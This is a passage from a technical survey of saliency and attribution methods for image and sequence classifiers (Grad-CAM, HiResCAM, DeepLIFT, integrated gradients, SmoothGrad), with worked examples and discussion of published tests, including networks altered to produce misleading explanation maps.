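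Draelos and Carin argue that these results do not count in favour of Grad-CAM. A network may recognize a train by its tracks, and a correct explanation would then highlight the tracks and overlap poorly with the train. Nobody can outline the regions a network used without already knowing how it works, so Draelos and Carin accept only a mathematical proof as evidence of correctness. Their argument also weakens the box test as evidence for Grad-CAM, because the test shows that the maps find objects but not that the network relied on those objects.

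The objection seems right, but it also applies to the HiResCAM paper's own examples. In a network that detects abnormalities in chest scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung findings, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and heart. The lungs are the more plausible answer, but that doesn't show that HiResCAM is correct. The paper also reports that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used is always zero, but it defines those locations by the same products that HiResCAM computes.

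### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the methods on a network with a known blind spot. They trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet but fixed at zero every weight connecting the lower nine of the last convolutional layer's 14 rows to the first fully connected layer. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows cannot affect any logit. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% without the blind spot.

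They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip at the bottom. One set combined two photographs, and an image generator produced the other. They measured how much of a map lay in the blind strip by taking the square root of the sum of squared values there and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on the first set and 0.216 on the second, while HiResCAM averaged 0 on both. A uniform map would score about 0.49, so Grad-CAM does favour the visible part, but the correct value is 0. Score-CAM, which weights the feature maps without using gradients, scored 0.199 and 0.185, so the problem comes from using a single weight per feature map, not from the gradient.

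Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analysed an untrained network with one convolutional layer, max-pooling and one linear layer that ignores the lower half. They proved that with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive even in that half, wherever the patch beneath a cell is not completely black. This is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network, because the weights are random and the ReLU removes negative values, so any chance of a positive value makes the average positive.

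HiResCAM avoids the blind strip, but its enlarged map leaves too much of the image blank. The map is blank over the bottom 136 pixel rows, or 61% of the image, although only the bottom 54 are hidden from the network. The other 82 rows can still affect the logits, because each cell in the last layer receives input from a much larger area than the patch directly beneath it. Simple enlargement does not account for this larger area in HiResCAM, CAM or Grad-CAM, so the guarantee that Draelos and Carin prove applies to the cells of the last layer and not to the pixels.

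### Earlier layers

Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps for VGG-16 and AlexNet located the object less and less well when taken from layers closer to the input, even though those layers have more cells and so could give sharper maps. They attribute this to the earlier units responding only to small local features.

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, trace the failure to the averaging. Features closer to the input are less specific to a class, so classes differ in where the gradient is positive and where it is negative. Suppose an early feature map responds equally to edges on a dog and on a cat. For "dog", the gradient is 3 at the dog's edges and −3 at the cat's, and for "cat" it is the reverse. If each animal has the same number of edges, both averages are 0, so the feature map gets the same weight for both classes even though their gradients differ.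 Averaging loses much less information in the last layer, where a feature map may respond only to dogs' faces.

This also limits the agreement with CAM, because in a ResNet the gradient is the same in every cell of a map only at the last convolutional layer. Rebuffi and colleagues recommend combining layers instead of choosing one. For several saliency methods, a weighted average of the maps from all layers consistently located objects better than the map from the best single layer.

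The way feature maps are weighted can change which network ranks higher. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much the maps of three chest X-ray classifiers changed during further training. They applied two descendants of Grad-CAM to the same networks and images, using a layer before the last convolutional one. With LayerCAM, which gives each cell its own weight, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.777 between earlier and later maps, compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, which uses one weight per feature map, DenseNet201 scored higher than InceptionV3, 0.690 to 0.643.

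### Manipulated networks

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019), Viering, Wang and colleagues altered VGG-16 so that Grad-CAM produced maps of their choice. They added one feature map with very large values to the 512 in the last convolutional layer and gave it a large average gradient, so it outweighed all the others in Grad-CAM's sum.

In the simplest version, every cell of the new map has the value 100 for every photograph. After pooling, each cell feeds every unit of the first fully connected layer with a weight of 100, adding 10,000 to it. The unit's bias subtracts the total these cells add, so the logits stay the same, but the Grad-CAM map becomes flat. In a second version, the new map contains a smiley face, which then appears as the explanation for every photograph. The original network's accuracy was 71.592%, and both altered networks reached 71.594%, a difference that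 Viering and colleagues attribute to rounding.

Two further versions are harder to detect. In one, a small random network produces a different meaningless map for each photograph. In the other, the maps are normal unless the photograph contains a particular sticker, which they then highlight. Each version adds a single function to all the logits. This function changes each logit by at most 0.01 but has a very steep slope. Because the shift is the same for every logit, explaining the probability instead of the logit would remove its effect.

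That remedy does not generally work for the first two versions, because the added map can have a different gradient for each class. HiResCAM would not reliably help either, since the added map's values and gradients can be large in the same cells.

Viering and colleagues do not consider Grad-CAM broken, since it has proved useful for normally trained networks, but they argue that the altered networks are valid classifiers and should also have a valid explanation. The flat map and the smiley face are the same for every photograph, so they cannot explain why the network classifies one photograph differently from another. Grad-CAM still assigns them a large contribution because it multiplies their full values by the gradient, which implicitly treats zero as the baseline.

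## DeepLIFT, and when different methods give the same numbers, 2016 to 2018

Gradient times input and Grad-CAM both use zero as the baseline, whether or not zero means "no information" for that input. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) requires the user to choose a baseline, then explains the difference between the network's outputs on the actual input and on that baseline. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the method in full. An earlier version appeared in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016).

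### Finite steps instead of slopes

DeepLIFT first runs the baseline x̄ through the network and records the value of every unit. For any pixel or unit, Δ then stands for its value on the actual input minus its value on the baseline. The contributions C_i of the pixels must add up to the change in the logit:

Σ_i C_i = ΔS = S(x) − S(x̄)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It resembles conservation in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but the scores add up to a change in the logit instead of the logit itself.

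A pixel's multiplier is its contribution divided by its own change, m_i = C_i / Δx_i. It is the counterpart of a derivative for a finite step. Multipliers also combine like derivatives, in that one multiplies them along each path and adds up the paths, so a single backward pass is enough. In a layer of weighted sums, the multiplier of each connection is its weight. At a ReLU, or any other function f with a single input z, the Rescale rule uses

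m = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄),

where z̄ is the unit's value before the function when the network receives the baseline. If z and z̄ are almost equal, this ratio approaches the slope, and a program can use the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

The saturating function min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows the difference. At x = 2 its gradient is 0. With a baseline of 0, the value before the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the value after it goes from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½. The two connections each have a weight of −1, so the multiplier for x is (−1) · ½ · (−1) = ½. The contribution of x is ½ · 2 = 1, which equals the increase in the output.

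For the function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5. Covering one input at a time would show no effect, because the output stays at 1 when only one input drops to 0.

Finite steps also prevent sudden jumps in attribution. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x passes 10. At x = 10.1 it gives 10.1, although the unit outputs only 0.1; the bias of −10 accounts for the difference. DeepLIFT, again with a baseline of 0, gives 0.1.

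In the small network, all three hidden units are at zero on the baseline (0, 0). The ReLU multipliers at the input (2, 1) are therefore 1, 1 and 0, the same as the forward mask. DeepLIFT gives (6, −5) for class A, and so do gradient times input and the basic rule of LRP.

### Choosing the baseline

The numbers change if the baseline is (0, 2), with the second pixel bright and the first one black. The hidden units then go through these changes:

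| Hidden unit | Before ReLU, from baseline to input | After ReLU, from baseline to input | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −2 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 |
| h₂ | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| h₃ | 2 to −1 | 2 to 0 | 2/3 |

With the output weights 4, −1 and 2, the multipliers of the two pixels are:

m₁ = 4 · ⅓ · 1 − 1 · 1 · 1 + 2 · ⅔ · (−1) = −1

m₂ = 4 · ⅓ · (−1) − 1 · 1 · 1 + 2 · ⅔ · 1 = −1

The first pixel rose by 2 and the second fell by 1, so the contributions are (−2, 1). They sum to −1, which matches the logit's fall from 2 on the baseline to 1 on the input. The first pixel counted strongly for class A when compared with a black image, but it counts against class A here. Both maps are correct, but they use different baselines, so a DeepLIFT map means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

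Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they chose an all-zero image, which matches the background. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or many shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results across the copies.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed alteration may score zero for "elephant", and using it as the baseline could make the map show features of the microscope. A black image and pure noise both contain no signal, though black may give cleaner edges. For text they use a vector of zeros because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, although the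 zero vector does not correspond to any real word.

With a black baseline, a black object still receives a contribution of 0, as it does under gradient times input when black is 0. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, describe this as a bias towards white pixels, which can differ from the baseline by 255 brightness levels. They suggest averaging over several random baselines close to the input. This treats dark and bright pixels more equally, but a baseline that resembles the input no longer represents the absence of information.

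Ancona and colleagues point out that networks have no special value for "missing", so a baseline has to use a value that also occurs in real inputs. Their digit images ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, which makes a baseline of zeros a uniform grey image. In one of their networks, the empty middle of a "0" then received a high contribution. That is reasonable with a grey baseline, because the middle is darker than the baseline, but it would be impossible with a black one.

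### Which output to explain

Explaining a probability causes a separate problem for a method whose contributions must add up to the change in output. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (100, 0) the output is almost 1, and the first input receives the whole change of about 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is still almost 1, so each input receives about 0.25. The first input's contribution halves even though it adds 100 to the logit in both cases, so Shrikumar and colleagues explain the logit instead.

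To account for softmax, they then subtract the mean contribution over all classes. In the small network with the baseline (0, 0), the maps are (6, −5) for class A and (2, −5) for class B, with a mean of (4, −5). Subtracting the mean leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The second pixel's contribution becomes zero because it affects both logits equally. The subtraction also removes any shared term added to every logit, which addresses the weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret described for logit gradients.

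### Contributions that cancel

The Rescale rule gives every signal that enters a unit the same multiplier. For example, a network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), the ReLU receives −2 and outputs 0, so its multiplier is 0. Rescale therefore attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, even though the output would have been 0 if x₂ had stayed at 0. Gradient times input and guided backpropagation also give all the credit to a single input.

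Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It separates the change in z into a positive part Δz⁺ and a negative part Δz⁻. It then measures how much each part changes the unit's output, once on its own and once after the other part, and takes the average:

Δh⁺ = ½ [f(z̄ + Δz⁺) − f(z̄)] + ½ [f(z̄ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z̄ + Δz⁻)]

Δh⁻ is defined the same way, with the two parts exchanged. In the example, Δz⁺ is 1 and Δz⁻ is −3. The positive part alone raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, but it has no effect when added after the negative part, so Δh⁺ = ½. The negative part alone has no effect, but it lowers the output from 1 to 0 when added after the positive part, so Δh⁻ = −½. Each input then receives a contribution of ½.

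These averages are the Shapley values of the two parts. In the small network, RevealCancel also gives the Shapley values of the pixels. With the baseline (0, 0), the logit of class A is 6 if only the first pixel is present, 1 if only the second is, and 1 if both are. The first pixel adds 6 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, averaging 3, and the second pixel adds 1 or −5, averaging −2. RevealCancel gives the same values, (3, −2), partly because it accounts for the third hidden unit, which the second pixel would activate if the first did not keep it inactive. The match is exact because the network has only two pixels and one hidden layer. In larger networks, RevealCancel only approximates Shapley values.

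An even split is not obviously better. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same example, min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), and say it is also reasonable to credit only x₁, because x₁ alone determines the output near this input. They consider the choice somewhat subjective. A practical drawback of RevealCancel is that it may give a contribution to noise below a unit's activation threshold, while the Rescale rule gives such noise none.

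### Digits and DNA

To test DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They then tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its contribution to the target digit from its contribution to the original digit. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the network's output shifted towards the target.

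DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the preference further than the other backward-pass methods over about 1,000 test images. The Rescale rule did less well, and guided backpropagation separated the two digits poorly. Integrated gradients, which average gradients over inputs between the baseline and the image, did about as well as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation is not common in networks trained on these digits, so this experiment provides little evidence about how well DeepLIFT handles saturation, the problem it was meant to solve. The test also suits methods with a black baseline, because erasing a pixel sets it to black.

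The DNA experiment tests a known interaction. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each of two motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained one network with two convolutional layers to predict whether a sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1 and whether it contained TAL1.

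A TAL1 motif should matter for the TAL1 task and not for the GATA1 task, but guided backpropagation multiplied by the input gave it a positive value for both. The values from guided backpropagation and gradient times input also jumped once a stretch of DNA matched the motif well enough, and barely differed between good matches and better ones. This is the same threshold problem as in ReLU(x − 10), now in a trained network, and it could give a weak match far too high a value.

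Detecting whether a sequence contains both motifs resembles computing min(x₁, x₂), since neither motif counts without the other. In sequences that contained both, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a value of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. Using it in the convolutional layers as well added noise, so the best combination used the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer.

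The DNA result is stronger evidence than the digit result because the researchers knew which letters determined the right answer. RevealCancel worked best throughout the digit network, but a mixture of rules worked best in the DNA network. Without planted motifs, a user would have had no simple way to find out which mixture to use.

### Integrated gradients and equivalent networks

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as another way past saturation. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in the input:

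IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

For min(x, 1) from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives a contribution of 1, as with DeepLIFT. The contributions always add up to the change in the output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which takes one backward pass per point, while DeepLIFT needs only one in total.

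The method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a fault in the architecture of a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Atoms with different neighbours received identical contributions because the network had not fully combined the features of single atoms with those of pairs of atoms.

They preferred integrated gradients to DeepLIFT because of a requirement they call implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, an attribution method should give them the same map. Their example is a pair of networks with two inputs:

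f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the inner ReLU. The order makes no difference when x₁ is at least 1, and both networks output 0 when x₁ is below 1. At the input (3, 1), both output 1.

With the baseline (0, 0), the outer ReLU's input in f rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½ and DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5). In g, the input to the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The outer ReLU's multiplier is 1, so DeepLIFT gives (2, −1). Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks because they use only gradients of the whole function, which do not depend on how a network computes it.

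Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule not holding for finite differences. In a single chain of steps, however, ratios of finite differences do multiply correctly, because the intermediate differences cancel. The failure arises when several inputs meet at a unit, because each input's share then depends on where in the network they meet.

They also count LRP among the methods that fail, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this claim. It is true if LRP's basic rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, which gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. If the rule includes the bias, it gives (3, −1) for both, because in a ReLU network it then equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function.

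The requirement matters in practice because a network usually has more weights than it needs, so two training runs could in principle produce the same function with different weights. A reader who sees (2, −1) will normally take it as a fact about how the output depends on the inputs, and for that purpose the order of the subtraction should not matter. It is also defensible to want a map that describes how a particular network arrives at its output, which f and g do differently.

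### When the formulas coincide

Ancona and colleagues showed that gradient times input, the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT all fit into the path formula for the gradient, with a different factor in place of the slope at each nonlinear function. Each method then multiplies the sum over paths by the input or by its difference from the baseline. The factors are:

- gradient times input: f′(z)
- epsilon rule of LRP, as ε shrinks to zero: f(z) / z
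- DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule: (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

The factor for DeepLIFT is simply its multiplier. For LRP, the proof goes down the network layer by layer. Suppose that the relevance of an upper unit j is its output times some factor, R_j = a_j M_j. This holds at the logit, with M = 1. When ε vanishes, the rule gives a lower unit i

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · a_j M_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · M_j.

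The lower unit's relevance is again its output times a factor. The chain rule gives this factor when the slope of f is replaced by a_j / z_j, which equals f(z_j)/z_j. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives each pixel's relevance as its value times the modified gradient.

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. These are also its slopes, so the epsilon rule gives the same result as gradient times input. If the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, every unit is zero at the baseline. DeepLIFT's factor is then (f(z) − 0)/(z − 0), or f(z)/z, so DeepLIFT produces the same map as the other two methods. Integrated gradients also produces this map, because scaling the input up from zero never switches a unit on or off in such a network.

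The agreement ends when any of these conditions fails:

| Case | Gradient times input | Epsilon rule, ε near 0 | DeepLIFT, Rescale | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, baseline (0, 0) | (6, −5) | (6, −5) | (6, −5) | (6, −5) |
| Small network, baseline (0, 2) | (6, −5) | (6, −5) | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| min(x, 1) at 2, baseline 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f at (3, 1), baseline (0, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
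| g at (3, 1), baseline (0, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| tanh(x) at 2, baseline 0 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Gradient times input and the epsilon rule still agree in a ReLU network with biases, provided the rule counts the bias in the denominator. DeepLIFT gives different numbers because the biases make the hidden units nonzero on the baseline. For f and g, the input attributions from the first two methods add up to 2 although the output is 1, because the bias accounts for −1, whereas DeepLIFT never assigns anything to a bias.

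*Other activation functions.* Without biases and with a zero baseline, the epsilon rule still agrees with DeepLIFT for tanh, because tanh passes through zero. It no longer agrees with gradient times input, because tanh flattens out gradually. At z = 2, the slope of tanh is only 0.07, whereas f(z)/z is 0.48.

A sigmoid is worse for the epsilon rule because it outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so f(z)/z grows without limit near zero. If a sigmoid unit receives 1 and −0.99, the rule assigns them about 50 and −50. DeepLIFT assigns them about 0.25 and −0.25, because it subtracts the unit's baseline output of 0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave no meaningful maps for digit networks with sigmoid units.

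Some networks for text, such as LSTMs, multiply the outputs of two units. Ancona and colleagues use ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) as an example. At (3, 2) with a zero baseline, the output is 4. If a program applies DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to the two ReLUs and the ordinary gradient to the product, each input receives 4. The total is then 8, but DeepLIFT's summation property requires it to equal the change in output from the baseline, which is 4. Integrated gradients give 2.67 and 1.33, which sum to 4.

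Max-pooling can cause the same failure because the public DeepLIFT program also used the ordinary gradient there. If the baseline is (0, 1) and the input is (2, 1), the maximum rises by 1, but the first entry receives an attribution of 2.

In a network with a single hidden layer, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule always equals integrated gradients, whatever the baseline. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the value before each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so the ReLU's average slope equals the Rescale multiplier. In deeper networks, the values in the upper layers no longer change at a constant rate, and the two methods can give different results, as they do for g.

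The disagreement seems to be small in ordinary classifiers. Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on digits, photographs and film reviews, and found that DeepLIFT was faster than integrated gradients and approximated it well, except in an LSTM. In a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same results because the network behaved almost like a linear model. Similar maps from several methods are therefore weak evidence that a map is right, since the formulas may coincide for that network.

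### Sorting methods by Taylor terms

Researchers later tried to explain more of the differences between methods using higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion. In their 2021 framework, Deng and colleagues separate terms that contain a single input, such as x₁², from terms that contain several, such as x₁²x₂. Single-input terms clearly belong to their input, so methods differ mainly in how they divide the shared terms. Integrated gradients divides a shared term in proportion to its exponents, giving ⅔ of x₁²x₂ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂, while Shapley values divide it equally.

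Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, illustrate this with a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is

3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book,

where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the score is 5. Shapley values give the book 3⅔, which is its own effect plus a third of the shared one. Removing one object at a time gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, so it counts the shared effect three times.

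They propose that a fair method should give each input all of its individual effect, divide each shared effect only among the inputs involved, and leave no part of a shared effect unassigned. By their analysis, Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule meet all three principles.

The 2021 paper proves only that DeepLIFT equals integrated gradients within one layer. DeepLIFT gives f and g different maps, so its maps cannot come from a formula built from the Taylor terms of the whole function.

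How to interpret gradient times input also depends on where the expansion starts. The 2021 paper starts at the actual input, which makes gradient times input the first-order part. The 2023 paper starts at the baseline but still describes gradient times input as a purely individual effect. In the study-room example, the gradient for the book is 3 + 2 · 1 · 1 = 5, which includes the shared effect.

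A more basic limit is that ReLU networks do not have a useful Taylor expansion over long distances. Both f and g are flat around (0, 0), so all their derivatives there are zero, and the expansion predicts an output of 0 at (3, 1) instead of 1. Both papers use softplus, a smooth approximation, instead of ReLU. The frameworks help show what kind of effect a method counts, but their theorems do not carry over exactly to the ReLU networks that people usually explain.

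### Shifting the input

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* turned the dependence on a baseline into a test. Its two digit classifiers, whose pixel scales differ by a shift of m = −1, have identical weights. Only the biases in the first layer differ, to compensate for the shift:

b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Both networks then compute the same values in every layer, so both have an accuracy of 98.3%. A method passes if it gives both networks the same map, a property the paper calls input invariance.

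Guided backpropagation passes, as plain gradients do, because the weights and masks are the same in both networks. The basic rule of LRP fails, as gradient times input does. In the small network, if we subtract 1 from each pixel and adjust the biases, the input changes from (2, 1) to (1, 0), but the gradient for class A stays (3, −5), so gradient times input changes from (6, −5) to (3, 0).

Integrated gradients fail with a baseline of zeros but pass with a black image, if "black" means the lowest pixel value in the data. That value shifts with the data, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same. The paper did not test DeepLIFT, but the same reasoning applies because the Rescale rule uses only differences from the baseline. In the shifted small network, the baseline (0, 0) gives (3, 0), while the baseline (−1, −1), the new black, gives (6, −5) again.

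The shift does not have to be the same for every pixel. When it was a checkerboard pattern, integrated gradients also failed with the black image, and the pattern appeared in the maps. The researchers then designed a shift to produce a drawing of a cat. For a chosen digit x and a desired map ŝ, gradient times input produces ŝ after the shift

m = ŝ / (∂S/∂x) − x,

with the division done separately for each pixel. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, the basic LRP rule and integrated gradients with either baseline. It did not appear with PatternAttribution, a method that Kindermans and colleagues based on directions learned from the data, because adding a constant to the data does not change its covariances.

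These pictures are weaker evidence against integrated gradients than they seem, because the failure comes from using a uniform image as the baseline for data that no longer have a uniform background. The cat is the same in every image, so it contains no information about the digit, and a sensible baseline should include it. With the same shift added to the old baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both return the original map. Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule can't be fixed this way, because their baseline is always zero.

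*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* notes that normalizing the data first would also undo this kind of shift for many methods, but would not cover every possible transformation. A cat in the heatmap of a digit is easy to notice, but in audio or text a badly chosen baseline may leave no recognizable trace.

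## SmoothGrad, from 2017

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of a photograph, each with different random noise added to its pixels. It computes each map with the unmodified chain rule. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the grain in gradient maps comes from meaningless small-scale changes in the gradient. To illustrate, they gradually added a tiny amount of noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives changed considerably, even though the first and last versions looked identical to a person and the network classified every version correctly.

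### The algorithm and its evidence

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score at the noisy image.
3. Repeat this n times with new noise and average the gradients, including their signs.

Written as a formula, with ε_k for the noise in copy k, the map is

(1/n) Σ_k ∇S_c(x + ε_k).

Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. A share of 10–20% best balanced a clean map against keeping the structure of the photograph. For pixels from 0 to 255, 15% is a standard deviation of about 38 brightness levels. They found little visible change beyond 50 samples and warn that the best noise level depends on the image.

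The evidence was mainly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen photographs and found that SmoothGrad kept the highlights on the object more consistently than plain or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. For photographs with two objects, they subtracted one class's map from the other's and judged that SmoothGrad separated the classes best. They also found that training the network on noisy images made its gradient maps cleaner, though this produces a different network.

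The SmoothGrad paper presented its explanation as a conjecture. Noise might instead affect some textures more than others, and the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might be important to the network. A cleaner picture isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

### The gradient of a smoothed network

Let S̃(x) be the average score over all possible noise, S̃(x) = E[S(x + ε)]. Averaging and differentiating can change places, also in a ReLU network, because noise almost never lands exactly on a kink. Therefore

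E[∇S(x + ε)] = ∇E[S(x + ε)] = ∇S̃(x).

With enough samples, SmoothGrad thus gives the exact gradient of S̃, the network's score function after a Gaussian blur. The blur averages scores over nearby images, not heatmap values over neighbouring pixels. Unlike guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad computes a true gradient, but of S̃ rather than the network's original score function.

The saturating function min(x, 1) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. With σ = 1, a noisy copy of this input has a probability of about 0.16 of falling below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. The smoothed function outputs about 0.92 at this point instead of 1 and is still rising.

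In the small network at (2, 1), noise can switch hidden units on or off, so each unit's mask becomes its probability of being active. The first unit computes x₁ − x₂, which is 1 without noise. The noise in the two pixels combines to a standard deviation of √2, so the unit is active with probability Φ(1/√2) = 0.760, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probabilities for the other two units are Φ(3/√2) = 0.983 and Φ(−1/√2) = 0.240. For class A, this gives

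0.760 · 4 · (1, −1) + 0.983 · (−1) · (1, 1) + 0.240 · 2 · (−1, 1) ≈ (1.58, −3.54),

compared with a plain gradient of (3, −5). The third unit now counts although it is silent on the actual input. The smoothed logit is also different, at 2.19 instead of 1.

The noise width is a free choice, and it changes the result a great deal:

| σ | min(x, 1) at x = 2 | Class A at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0 | (3, −5) |
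| 0.5 | 0.02 | (2.53, −4.53) |
| 1 | 0.16 | (1.58, −3.54) |
| 2 | 0.31 | (0.97, −2.68) |
| Approaching infinity | 0.5 | (0.5, −1.5) |

In the last row, every hidden unit is active half the time for any input, so class A gets the same map for every image. A larger σ removes more local irregularities but also more of the detail specific to the image. No value of σ is inherently correct, because σ determines the size of the neighbourhood the map describes.

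Smoothing helps against the tiny ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret added to a loss, 0.001 · sin(10,000x), whose slope reaches 10. Averaging exactly over noise with σ = 0.001 multiplies the ripple's slope by e⁻⁵⁰, which almost eliminates it. With 50 samples, the ripple still leaves a typical error of about 1. Smoothing does not help against a term shared by all the logits. Adding 5x₂ to both logits of the small network changes the SmoothGrad map for class A to (1.58, 1.46).

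Even without a ripple, averaging over few samples gives an unreliable map. In the small network with σ = 1, the first pixel's derivative has a standard deviation of about 2.6 across noisy copies. The correct value is 1.58, but an average over 5 copies is typically off by about 1.15, and an average over 50 copies by about 0.36.

Gaussian noise can also push pixels outside the range of real images. Half the draws make a completely black pixel darker than black, while with 15% noise a mid-grey pixel almost never leaves the range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these impossible values and puts their share at about 12.6%. A network may behave normally just outside the range, so this does not mean that 12.6% of a map is wrong. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with two later methods: NoiseGrad, which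 adds noise to the weights instead of the pixels, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both.

### Absolute values, squares and variances

The derivation applies only if the average includes the signs. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling, so the result is no longer the gradient of S̃. A further variant, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. For class A of the small network, with σ = 1, the exact values are:

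| Quantity over the noisy copies | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Signed average (SmoothGrad) | 1.58 | −3.54 |
| Average absolute value | 3.01 | 4.03 |
| Average square | 9.07 | 19.14 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 6.58 | 6.58 |

The average of the squared gradients equals the square of their signed average plus their variance. For the first pixel, this is 1.58² + 6.58 = 9.07. The squared variant therefore mixes the slope of the smoothed function with the variability of the gradient.

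VarGrad measures only the gradient's variability, and here it gives the pixels the same value. In the linear model S = 5x, the gradient is constant, so VarGrad is 0 however important x is. For min(x, 1) with σ = 1, VarGrad is 0.13 both at x = 0, where the slope is 1, and at x = 2, where the slope is 0. It is highest at the kink, x = 1. In a VarGrad map, a bright pixel's influence changes within the neighbourhood but isn't necessarily large.

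Software libraries differ in what they compute under the name SmoothGrad. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch networks, offers the average, the average square and the variance as separate options. Its plain gradient method returns absolute values by default, so smoothing it with the default setting gives the second row of the table instead of the first.

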